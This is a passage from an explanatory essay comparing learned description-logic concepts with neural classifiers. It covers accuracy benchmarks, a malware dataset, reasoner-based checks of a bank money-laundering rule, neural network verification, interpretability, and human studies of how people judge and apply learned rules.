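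The effect of shortening concepts on accuracy varies by dataset. On Hepatitis, the shortest concepts lose 0.20 and score about the same as ⊤. On Mammographic, cutting the length from 20 to 3 lowers the score by only 0.03. On Lymphography, the shortest concepts are the best, presumably because the longer ones overfit the training data. On Mutagenesis, Nctrer and Premier League, the weight does not affect the score because a short concept is already perfect.

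On Carcinogenesis, EvoLearner's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 with longer concepts. By this measure, the longer concepts still do no better than ⊤, which accepts everything and scores 0.71 on the same task in the 2026 paper.

The Hepatitis row also makes short concepts look less accurate than they need to be. Bounded fitting reached 0.81 on Hepatitis with five nodes. EvoLearner's lengths count a quantifier and its role separately, so a five-node concept might have a length of 8 or 10 on this scale, where EvoLearner scores roughly 0.7. The folds and software differ, but it seems that good short concepts existed and that EvoLearner's search often missed them when it was made to favour short concepts. Such a curve shows the trade-off between length and accuracy for one learner, and a better search can improve it.

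A small difference in length can still matter. On the "uncle" task, EvoLearner finds a correct definition with eight nodes:

Male ⊓ (∃hasSibling.Parent ⊔ ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)

CELOE finds one with seven:

(Son ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ ∃married.Sister

The second half of CELOE's concept is true of a man whose wife has a brother, even if that brother has no children. In the training data this shortcut was right often enough for CELOE to keep it.

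### Problems with a known answer

Nobody knows what concept, if any, determines the SML-Bench labels, so a low score could be due to either the data or the learner. The tests on the YAGO knowledge base avoid this problem because for each one there is a concept that fits the labelled examples perfectly.

For the 2025 paper, Funk and colleagues wrote 70 ALC concepts by hand, used them to label objects in YAGO, and ran the learners to find concepts that fit the labels. The 45 family problems use deeply nested concepts, such as "has a child who has both a daughter and a son". The 25 language problems use shallow concepts with many names, such as "speaks at least one of these three languages and does not speak that one".

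Because SPaCEL leads early on the family problems, a user who wants a quick answer may prefer it to bounded fitting. However, its concepts are longer, and it sometimes fails, as it did on the five problems it never solved.

The 120 problems in the 2026 paper are harder, because only concepts with counting can fit them. To build one, Funk and colleagues took a group of people whom no ALC concept distinguishes and divided it into subgroups that concepts with counting can distinguish. They used representatives of half the subgroups as positive examples and representatives of the other half as negative examples. They then combined some of these problems into larger ones, with up to 35 examples. On all the problems, bounded fitting found concepts within five minutes that had higher accuracy and F1-scores than those from EvoLearner and TDL.

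But it found a perfect fit for only some of them, even though one always existed. The labels follow no rule beyond the division into halves, so the test measures how well a learner can fit given labels, not how well the concepts would classify new people.

### A larger test on malware

SML-Bench is small by modern machine-learning standards. Lymphography has only 148 objects, so a test fold contains at most 15. *On the Prospects of EL and ELU Concept Learners for Explainable Malware* (Demovič, Švec and colleagues, 2025) tested six concept learners on larger samples from EMBER, a dataset of 800,000 labelled Windows programs. One sample had 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless programs chosen at random. Another had 5,000 programs from one malware family, WannaCry, and 15,000 harmless programs. Each learner had two hours and was evaluated with five-fold cross-validation.

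OCEL and CELOE, both part of DL-Learner, could use an expressive language. The other four learners were limited to EL or to EL with "or". "False alarms" means the share of harmless programs that the concept classifies as malicious.

| Learner | Random sample: accuracy | Random sample: false alarms | WannaCry: accuracy | WannaCry: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEL | 72% | 31% | 94% | 0% |
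| CELOE | 71% | 42% | 83% | 17% |
| ELTL | 67% | 58% | 83% | 21% |
| DELTL | 63% | 18% | 80% | 0% |
| SPELL | 69% | 23% | 87% | 1% |
| ALC-SAT | 68% | 35% | 86% | 2% |

None of these learners would make a usable virus scanner for malware in general. ELTL ties for the highest F1-score on the random sample, 0.74, while raising false alarms on more than half of the harmless programs. (⊤ would get 0.67.)

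More data did not help much. Demovič and colleagues also ran the learners on a random sample of 1,000 programs. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 programs changed each learner's accuracy by at most three percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy may instead be limited by a vocabulary that does not capture what makes a program malicious, or by searches that could not find a good concept in two hours.

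WannaCry is easier because its samples resemble one another, and a longer concept clearly helps here. One of CELOE's concepts has five nodes and describes programs that create a file and contain path strings. One of OCEL's has 25 nodes, adding a condition on process handling and requiring the program to perform at most one action from a list of eight. On average, OCEL's concepts raise almost no false alarms, while CELOE's flag about one harmless program in six.

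The gap between the two learners is wider than in the published F1-scores. Demovič and colleagues report 0.86 for both, but CELOE's precision of 0.62 and recall of 0.83 give an F1-score of 0.71.

OCEL's extra condition is also harder to read than necessary. The concept already requires the program to create a file, which is one of the eight listed actions, so "at most one" means that the program does nothing else on the list. Demovič and colleagues single out this kind of restriction as hard for people to interpret.

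### Are neural classifiers more accurate?

Demovič and colleagues cite an accuracy of 92.7% for an earlier study that used all of EMBER's features, about 20 percentage points above the best concept learner on the random sample. They present that study as an example of black-box learning, which includes neural networks and other methods. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the two tests used different samples and inputs. The concept learners had only the information that a malware ontology could express, which may explain some of the gap.

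Chemistry seems to offer a better comparison, because researchers have tested neural networks on predicting which molecules cause mutations, although datasets with similar names can contain different data. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), which explains graph neural networks, uses a dataset called Mutagenicity, which has 4,337 molecules and is separate from SML-Bench's Mutagenesis. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015) uses a dataset called Mutagenesis, with 188 molecules, but warns that many published results on it rely on additional features supplied by experts. Scores from studies with different features are not comparable, because a single number can decide the whole task, as the one-node concepts show.

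The 2015 paper suggests one way a neural model could have an advantage. Its network starts from a set of logical rules and learns a weight for each. No rule is useful for prediction by itself as a strict yes-or-no condition, but the weighted combination is. A concept has no weights, so a learner can use such weak evidence only by spelling out which combinations count, which makes the concept longer.

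A fair test would give a concept learner and a neural network the same facts, including numeric features, and the same training and test examples. None of the comparisons above does this, so they cannot show whether short concepts are less accurate than neural classifiers, or by how much.

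## What can be checked in a learned concept that is hard to check in a neural classifier?

Even if short concepts turned out to be less accurate than neural classifiers, people might still prefer them because they are easier to check. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The concept is itself the classifier, so there is no separate explanation that might be wrong.
2. It has a fixed meaning.
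3. It is short enough to read.
4. The reader understands the names in it.

If all four hold, a person can work out how the concept will classify a new case, and a program can test claims about cases nobody has thought of yet.

A learned concept classifies examples itself, but so does a neural network, so this is an advantage only over explanations of networks. Köhler and Heindorf make this comparison when they criticise an earlier method that explains a graph neural network with pictures of typical subgraphs. A person can apply such an explanation only roughly, because whether a new graph resembles one of the pictures depends on distances inside a neural network, whereas a concept can classify a new node directly.

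A network's meaning is nearly as fixed as a concept's, since its weights determine its output apart from rounding, which matters only in borderline cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two programs can give slightly different outputs for the same network and input, for instance because they add numbers in a different order. The organisers therefore had to prescribe one version of the software that runs the networks. Evaluating a concept like the bank's involves no rounding, but the result can depend on whether missing facts count as false or as unknown.

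The argument that learned concepts are easier to inspect depends mostly on their length and the names in them, and a problem with either can weaken it. The learners in the accuracy tests returned concepts ranging from one node to over 53,000.

### Five checks on the bank's two concepts

The two shortest concepts that fit the investigators' examples are easy to check because they are short and their names are easy to understand, so they illustrate checking under good conditions. Below, missing facts count as false.

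The simplest check is to trace one decision. ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal is true of a1 because a1 pays b1, b1 pays c1, and c1 is a criminal. It is false of a4 because a4 pays only b3, b3 pays only d, and d has no label. An investigator can compare each of these facts with the bank's records. A neural network's decision is just as easy to trace, but the trace consists of all the multiplications and additions that led to the output, and most of the numbers in it can't be compared with any entry in the records.

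The investigator may also want to know what would change the decision. The database has 12 facts that someone could remove, and there are 118 facts that someone could add using the existing accounts and names. A program can try all 130 changes one at a time. These are the ones that stop each concept from being true of a1:

| Concept | Removing one fact | Adding one fact |
|---|---|---|
| ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal | a1's payment to b1, b1's payment to c1, or the label on c1 | none |
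| ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal | b1's payment to c1, or the label on c1 | a payment from a1 to any account except b1 and p1 |

The concept in the second row, ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, behaves oddly in two cases. If a1 also pays the criminal c1 directly, the concept stops being true of a1, because c1 is a payee that pays no criminal. If a1 instead cancels its only payment, the concept remains true of it. Adding facts can never make a concept false of an account if the concept contains neither "not" nor "all". A reader can confirm that this rule applies to the concept in the first row, ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, by looking at its constructors.

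The second oddity arises because ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal is true of every account that pays nobody. A program can find this fault by listing the accounts on which the two concepts disagree. The same test would work on a neural network if the data contained accounts that pay nobody. With a concept, a program can also establish the fault without any data, by proving that ¬∃pays.⊤ ("pays nobody") implies ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal in every possible database.

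Programs called reasoners carry out such proofs. To test whether C implies D, a reasoner tries to construct an object that satisfies C but not D. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the implication holds. For example, to test whether the repaired "all" concept, ∃pays.⊤ ⊓ ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal, implies ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, the reasoner tries to construct an account x that satisfies the repaired concept but doesn't pay anyone who pays a criminal.

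- x pays someone, so the reasoner adds a payee y.
- Everyone x pays must pay a criminal, so the reasoner adds a criminal z whom y pays.
- Nobody x pays may pay a criminal, so z must not be a criminal.

This is a contradiction, and there was no alternative at any step, so the implication holds. The converse is false, since the reasoner can construct a counterexample that a person can inspect, a small database containing an account with two payees, only one of whom pays a criminal.

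A reasoner can also use the ontology. Suppose again that, according to the ontology, cleared accounts pay only vetted accounts and vetted accounts pay no criminals. Then no cleared account can satisfy ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal, so that rule will never flag one. But the reasoner can show that ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal will flag a cleared account exactly when that account pays nobody. Both results assume that the bank's data are consistent with the ontology. If a cleared account did pay b1, the data would contradict the ontology, and the bank would have to find out which of them was wrong.

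Finally, the bank may want to compare two versions of a rule. Two concepts are equivalent if each implies the other. Suppose an engineer rewrites the rule as ∃pays.((Business ⊔ Personal) ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal), "pays a business or personal account that pays a criminal". Among the bank's ten accounts, both versions are true of a1 and a2 only, so comparing them on those accounts shows no difference. A reasoner finds that they are not equivalent, because the new version misses launderers who use an intermediary labelled neither Business nor Personal.

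### What the checks cost

| Check | Cases it covers | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a decision | one account | polynomial time |
| Trying every single change | one account and close variants of its data | polynomial time |
| Listing disagreements between two concepts | the accounts in the database | polynomial time |
| Implication or equivalence in EL, with or without an EL ontology | every database that obeys the ontology | polynomial time |
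| Implication or equivalence in ALC | every database | PSpace-complete |
| Implication, equivalence or conflict with an ALC ontology | every database that obeys the ontology | ExpTime-complete |

Evaluating ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal takes two passes over the payments, which is manageable even for the interbank network of 4.7 million transactions.

Finding the smallest combination of changes that reverses a decision is harder than trying single changes. Suppose a concept joins many groups of labels with "or", as in (A ⊓ B) ⊔ (B ⊓ C ⊓ D), and an account has all the labels. The account stops matching the concept only if it loses at least one label from every group. Finding the smallest set of labels to remove is the Hitting Set problem, so this check is NP-hard for long concepts.

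In the paper that introduced ALC, Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka proved that implication is PSpace-complete. When concepts combine many "or"s with many quantifiers, a reasoner may have to go through exponentially many attempts. It still needs little memory, because it can work on one branch of an attempt at a time and then discard it. If there is an ontology, every statement in it applies to every object the reasoner adds, which can force the reasoner to add very long chains of further objects. None of this matters in practice for a concept of three or ten nodes without an ontology, but it may matter with a large ontology, because the computation required then also depends on the ontology's length.

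### Forbidding some of the names

A reader can also easily check which attributes a concept uses by listing the names in it. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2021) study how to limit these names before learning starts in *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures*. Their example is an online bookstore where a user has marked some books as liked and others as disliked. A good concept might mention a book's genre or language but should leave out the author's age and gender. The store therefore gives the learner a signature, which is a list of the names it may use. In a 2020 paper on the same topic, Jung and colleagues give gender and skin colour as examples of what a signature might exclude.

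With complete data and no ontology, a restricted signature makes the problem no harder, because the program can delete every fact that contains an excluded name and proceed as usual. Suppose a privacy rule forbids the bank from using criminal records. Without the label Criminal, nothing distinguishes c1 from d, so nothing distinguishes b1 from b3 or a1 from a4. Since a1 is a positive example and a4 is a negative one, no ALC concept fits the examples.

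With an ontology, deleting excluded facts is not enough, because they can have consequences that involve only allowed names, and a decision procedure has to consider all of these consequences. The table shows how this affects the complexity of deciding whether a separating concept exists. Each problem is complete for the class shown. Weak separation here allows helper names, and ALCO is ALC with names for individual objects, such as Hemingway.

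| Language | Separation | All names allowed | Restricted signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALC or ALCI | weak | NExpTime | 2ExpTime |
| ALC or ALCI | strong | ExpTime | 2ExpTime |
| ALCO | weak | unknown in 2021 | 3ExpTime |
| ALCO | strong | unknown in 2021 | 2ExpTime |

Jung and colleagues connect the problem of strong separation to Craig interpolants, a classical idea in logic. If a formula φ implies a formula ψ, a Craig interpolant is a formula χ such that φ implies χ, χ implies ψ, and χ uses only names that occur in both φ and ψ.

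To apply this, we take a positive example a and a negative example b. The formula φₐ(x) contains the whole knowledge base with x in place of a, and φ_b(x) contains it with x in place of b. We replace the excluded names in each formula with fresh ones, different for each formula, so that the two formulas share only the allowed names. An interpolant χ between φₐ and ¬φ_b follows from what the knowledge base contains about a and contradicts what it contains about b, so χ is a strongly separating formula.

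Suppose the ontology states that audited accounts never pay audited accounts, and the database records that a is audited and that b pays itself. The concept may use only the name "pays". Since a is audited, it cannot pay itself, so "does not pay itself" strongly separates a from b.

The example also shows why the choice of language affects the complexity. First-order logic has an interpolant whenever φ implies ψ, so to decide whether one exists, a program only has to test the implication, which is ExpTime-complete here. But that interpolant may be impossible to write as a concept. ALC, for example, cannot express "does not pay itself". Deciding whether any interpolant can be written as a concept is 2ExpTime-complete. A user who accepts first-order formulas can get the separating formula from an existing theorem prover such as Vampire.

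A restricted signature limits which names a concept can contain, but an allowed name can still serve as a proxy for an excluded one. Suppose the bank freezes the accounts of known criminals, so that c1 also has the label Frozen. The concept ∃pays.∃pays.Frozen then contains no excluded name, fits the investigators' examples, and gives the same answer on every account as the rule that the privacy regulation was meant to prevent.

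An ontology can create a stand-in even when the data contain no facts about the allowed name. Jung and colleagues give an example of this form while comparing the power of different languages. In a bookstore version, the ontology states that books by young authors appear only with small presses. The database records that one book has a young author and that another is a novel, but it records no publishers. The concept "published only by small presses" contains only allowed names, but it separates the two books entirely by the author's age, because the knowledge base entails it for the book by the young author and not for the novel.

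The bank can look for stand-ins with the same learning tools. It can take the accounts with the excluded label as positive examples and all others as negative, and search for a short concept that uses only allowed names. Here the search returns Frozen, a concept of size 1. A label that matches criminal records for nine accounts in ten will not fit exactly but may still cause most of the harm, so approximate stand-ins need a different test. The bank can measure how often the learned rule's answers coincide with the excluded attribute. Both tests require the bank to keep a record of that attribute, even though the learner may not use it.

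### Verifying neural networks

Similar questions can be asked about a neural classifier. Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, gives the example of proving that a graph neural network never accepts a red node with more than three blue neighbours. "Never flags a cleared account" is the same kind of property. Such questions are closely related to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the network accepts at least one node in some graph.

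The table gives the worst-case complexity of satisfiability for some kinds of graph neural network. A network with a global readout can combine information from all nodes at once, whereas the others only pass information between neighbours.

| Classifier | Complexity |
|---|---|
| ALC concept, no ontology | PSpace-complete |
| Network with fixed-precision numbers | PSpace-complete |
| The same with a global readout | NExpTime-complete |
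| Network with exact fractions as node labels and a limit on the number of neighbours | NExpTime-complete |
| Network with exact fractions in its calculations that adds up neighbours and all nodes in the same layer | undecidable |

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) proved that verifying graph neural networks that use fixed-precision numbers is PSPACE-complete (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*). Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) showed that verification is decidable but highly intractable when these networks have a readout (*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*). These two results are the most relevant to real networks because computers use fixed-precision numbers.

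Exact fractions make the problem harder because a fraction can have any number of digits. In Sälzer's proof, one node label stores the memory of a simple computer as the digits of a few fractions. The network can then simulate reading or writing a symbol with one multiplication and one addition. Sälzer arranges the steps of a computation as the leaves of a tree, where each inner node stores the beginning and end of the part of the computation below it. A tree of height p has 2ᵖ leaves, so a network whose number of layers grows with p can check a computation of 2ᵖ steps. Deciding whether the network accepts anything then means deciding whether such a computation exists. A short concept can similarly hide information in its numeric thresholds.

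In the worst case, then, verifying a fixed-precision network belongs to the same complexity class as checking an ALC concept. The class describes how the computation needed grows with the length of the classifier, so a concept still has an advantage because it is short. A search that is exponential in the ten nodes of a concept is feasible, but one that is exponential in thousands of weights may not be. A very small network, like the one that computes ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal by adding and clipping, would be easy to verify too.

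Verification programs avoid the worst case where they can, and they have improved. Eleven teams submitted tools to the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The benchmarks included malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million weights and an image classifier with 138 million.

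Ladner and colleagues nevertheless describe neural network verification as "an open problem". Many of the benchmark properties concern small changes to one input, such as whether an image keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly. Some cover a larger range of inputs, but usually for networks with few inputs. For one new benchmark, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each. About 5% remained unsolved overall, and 14% for one network. Eight of the thirteen tools in the results also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A longer-term goal is for tools to supply a proof with each positive answer.

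Image classifiers are also hard to verify because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a cat. People can still specify robustness, meaning that small changes to an image should not change its classification. For labelled account data, "never flags a cleared account" is a precise requirement for both learned concepts and neural classifiers.

Graph neural networks are the closest neural counterpart to description logic concepts. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks with three layers. Its tool starts with the set of all inputs within a given distance of one graph and calculates a region that contains every possible output. The linear steps are exact, but each non-linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can double the number of cases. One design has 160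 such units per node, so a graph of ten nodes has 1,600. The tool therefore uses a region that is slightly larger than the exact one but easier to calculate.

The next table shows how many graphs were guaranteed to keep their classification when each number attached to their nodes could change by up to the given amount.

| Dataset | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 45 of 81 | 9 of 81 | 0 of 81 |
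| PROTEINS | 159 of 167 | 152 of 167 | 139 of 167 |
| Failures in a power grid | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The ENZYMES classifications may still be stable despite the zero, because the enlarged region may include outputs that the network never produces. But the tool spent 98 seconds on each graph without reaching a guarantee. These results also apply only when the links in each graph stay fixed, and a launderer would change those links by making new payments. Tumlin and colleagues mention other tools that cover some changes to links, but none of these results matches the guarantee for ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal that, in any database, adding payments never removes anyone from the concept.

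### Reading the inside of a network

Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal calculations to identify parts whose function people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow cases, such as the induction head, a component of language models that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The survey also reports that replacing a network's internal values and observing the effect gives good evidence about causes but takes a lot of computation, while faster methods are more approximate.

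A reader can inspect all of a learned concept, because the written expression is the entire classifier. For neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that current methods "explain only a fraction of model behaviour". They recommend that researchers report which parts they examined, because a statement such as "we found no deception circuit" means little if most of the network remains unexplored.

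Even a careful explanation of a small network can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023, one team proposed an explanation of the method these networks had learned. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them.

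Much of this research deals with language models, which do things that no short concept could do, so comparing them with concepts is not entirely fair. The comparison is fairer for classifiers of accounts or molecules, where either kind of model could do the job. An incomplete explanation can still be useful, for example to find a fault, but it is a poor basis for claiming that no fault exists.

### Long concepts, misleading names and causes

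Long concepts are a serious problem for the transparency argument. Nobody can read a definition of 3,700 symbols like those SPaCEL learned for the bus timetable, and proving what it implies may take far too much computation. But even such a concept isn't completely opaque, because a program can still evaluate it quickly, and if it is a list of clauses joined with "or", one clause that holds is enough to explain a "yes". To explain a "no", you have to show why every clause fails. A long list of clauses may therefore suit a bank better if it has to justify flagging accounts than if it has to justify ignoring them.

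The checks above provide no evidence that the accounts labelled Criminal belong to criminals, because they would give the same results if X17 replaced Criminal everywhere in the data, the ontology and the concepts. The label might mean a conviction, an accusation or a match with a name on a list. Helper names have no ordinary meaning, and Jung and colleagues concede that these names make concepts "less intuitive".

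A neural network may also have assigned the label. The trace of a1's decision then ends at "c1 is a criminal", and explaining that label requires inspecting the network. A short rule can also magnify the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly labels 1% of honest accounts as criminal, independently of one another. If an honest account pays ten others and each of those pays ten more, all honest and all different, these chains end at 100 accounts. The chance that at least one of the 100 is wrongly labelled is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal would flag most honest accounts with this pattern of payments.

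Barez and colleagues warn of a related problem in neural networks, where a part can have a plausible description without playing the described role in later calculations. Every name in a learned concept has a definite role in the calculation, but it may not describe the world correctly.

A readable rule need not identify a cause. The concept ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal covers anyone who pays someone who pays a criminal. If a1 stops paying b1, the concept stops being true of a1, but a launderer who does this is still a launderer. If c1 is a landlord with an old conviction, the rule flags everyone who pays one of the tenants. It is easy to establish how each fact affects a concept's decision, whereas doing so for a network may take many experiments. With either classifier, investigators need outside evidence to find out whether payments to b1 have anything to do with laundering, but the concept gives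 them a specific claim to investigate, that money from a1 reaches c1 through b1.

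## Do people understand shorter rules better?

The transparency argument assumes that people understand short concepts better than long ones. Whether this is true depends partly on what "understand" means. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define three properties that are easy to confuse:

- A rule is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
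- It is more justifiable if it conflicts with less of what the user already knows.
- It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone can apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but it conflicts with all experience of the weather. The bank's concept ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal has only three nodes but may not be very comprehensible, because a reader could wrongly think it is false of b2, which pays nobody.

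### Which of two rules do people prefer?

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of learned rules, usually a short one and a long one, and asked which was more plausible. The rules predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how good life is in a city, how well critics rate a film, and how many traffic accidents a country has. The researchers chose these subjects because most people can understand such rules but cannot tell from memory whether they are correct.

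They generated the rules in two ways. One program listed all rules of limited length that were accurate enough, and the researchers paired rules that correctly classified at least one case in common. The other program built each rule by adding conditions one at a time, and they ran two versions of it. The ordinary version favours conditions that quickly exclude negative examples, which produces short rules. The "inverted" version gives more weight to keeping the positive examples, which produces longer rules that cover a similar number of cases. On the mushroom data, for example, the ordinary version found the rule that mushrooms with a foul smell are poisonous, which correctly classifies 2,160 mushrooms with no exceptions. The inverted version found a rule with five conditions, on the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, which correctly classifies 2,192, also with no exceptions.

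The participants were online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who earned seven cents per judgement. They answered on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. They were told they did not need to check whether the rules were correct. Across five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgements. In about 900 of these, they rated single conditions or attributes instead of comparing rules. The first experiment tested the effect of length. A positive correlation in its results means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

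| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but showed no clear preference for longer or shorter rules on the other two subjects.

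The mushroom result looks the strongest, but it is based on only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treats all 250 judgements as independent, although there are 25 for each pair. If a few of the short rules were unconvincing for reasons unrelated to length, the correlation would still be large. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long one described its gills, stalk, ring and spores. People might reasonably distrust a rule that relies only on smell, whatever its length.

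### Why might a longer rule seem more plausible?

One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by describing Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asking people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the participants, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

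The comparison with rules is imperfect because adding a condition to a rule narrows it. If every account that pays a criminal is suspicious, then every business account that pays a criminal is suspicious too. Someone who thinks the longer rule is more likely to hold without exception is therefore right.

People may also prefer longer rules because they misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited people of both kinds, not only people who are both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with added quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true together. Only people who understood "and" in the logical sense could reliably pass. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules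 about cities disappeared, with the correlation falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, the correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.28.

This suggests that misreading explains some of the preference. However, the share of people who failed rose with the harder quiz, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. That quiz may have removed careless participants as well as those who misread "and", so the two groups may differ in other ways.

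The third experiment concerned the numbers that often accompany a learned rule. A rule's confidence is the share of the cases it covers that it classifies correctly, and its support reflects how many cases there are. One pair of rules predicted that films would get bad ratings:

| Rule | Films covered | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language films | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language films released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% |

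The difference in confidence means very little here, because the second figure is based on only 55 films and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. When participants saw such numbers, they tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (τ = 0.24), while support had no measurable effect on their choice. Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, so displaying both numbers may lead people to prefer rules that fit a small sample by luck.

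People may also like longer rules because one relevant-sounding condition seems to be enough to convince them, and a longer rule is more likely to contain one. In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant individual conditions and attributes were. The rating of a rule's most relevant condition predicted the rule's plausibility fairly well for cities (τ = 0.31), but relevance had no clear effect for traffic accidents.

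The weak evidence effect would work in the opposite direction. In experiments on forensic evidence, people who saw weak evidence of guilt sometimes became less convinced that the accused was guilty. A weak extra condition could similarly make a rule less plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test this effect directly, but they describe their relevance experiment as a "precursor" to a study of it.

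Finally, they tested whether people favour rules that mention familiar things. They estimated familiarity from how prominent each condition's Wikipedia article is in the network of links between articles, and found no statistically significant relationship between familiarity and plausibility.

### Preference is not understanding

Participants in these experiments were never asked to apply a rule, so the experiments did not measure comprehensibility. Plausibility can even increase as comprehensibility decreases. For example, a person who reads "and" as "or" may find a rule more plausible with each added condition, but also make more mistakes about which cases it covers.

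The distinction helps explain why earlier studies seem to conflict. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe two that measured performance. People answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models in a 2011 study, and larger decision trees were harder to use in a 2016 study. Studies of preference had more mixed results. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements, which they were expected to know about, but smaller models easier to understand for contact lenses. In a 1993 study, doctors rejected a decision-tree learner's rules as too short.

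The doctors may have had a good reason, because a short rule can tell two groups apart without describing either of them. "Has a trunk" is enough to distinguish elephants from other animals, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like also needs to be told that they are large, heavy and grey. A learner that returns the shortest fitting concept leaves out such details when they aren't needed to separate the examples.

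### Can people apply learned programs?

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured comprehensibility in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* by testing whether people could use logic programs to answer questions. The programs were written in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. One program defines a grandparent with four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, such as "X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y".

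In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course studied four programs about family relations and answered seven questions about each. Every program was named p, so students had to work out what it meant. Two of each student's programs included a helper name, p1, meaning "parent", which can make a definition much shorter. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw meaningless names instead.

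The lengths in the next table count every predicate and variable in the rules. The scores are averages over all students and both versions of each program.

| Program | Length without helper | Length with helper | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.2 |
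| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 4.2 |

The program with the longest version had the highest score. If half of the students saw that version, they must have averaged at least about 5.5, even if all the others had perfect scores. That is well above the 4.2 for "ancestor". Practice may partly explain this, since everyone saw the programs in the same order and had just worked on "grandparent". But "ancestor" came last and still had the lowest score. It is difficult because it refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y. The definition is short, but a reader may have to apply it several times to answer one question.

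Using the helper name to shorten a program made surprisingly little difference to how well students understood it. It cut the "great-grandparent" program by three quarters, but the researchers report an improvement only among students whose programs used meaningless names and who answered the questions before trying to name the program. That effect was marginally significant (p = 0.09).

Students who gave a program its correct name scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who gave a wrong one. Students who understand a program will be better at both naming and using it, so this difference doesn't show that naming helps. Asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

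Muggleton and colleagues then tested whether a learned program could teach people something they could not work out themselves. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemistry problem about which substances react to give off heat. Of 22 students who saw only examples, one found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. Their average rose to 5.24 after they saw the rules learned by Metagol, an inductive logic programming system.

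Practice cannot explain most of this improvement, because another 21 students, who saw the rules without taking the first test, averaged 4.33. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement was true, so guessing on those alone would give about 2.5 points. The students who scored 1.76 had probably left questions unanswered or said they did not know. The experiment compared having rules with having no rules, so it did not test whether shorter rules would have worked better.

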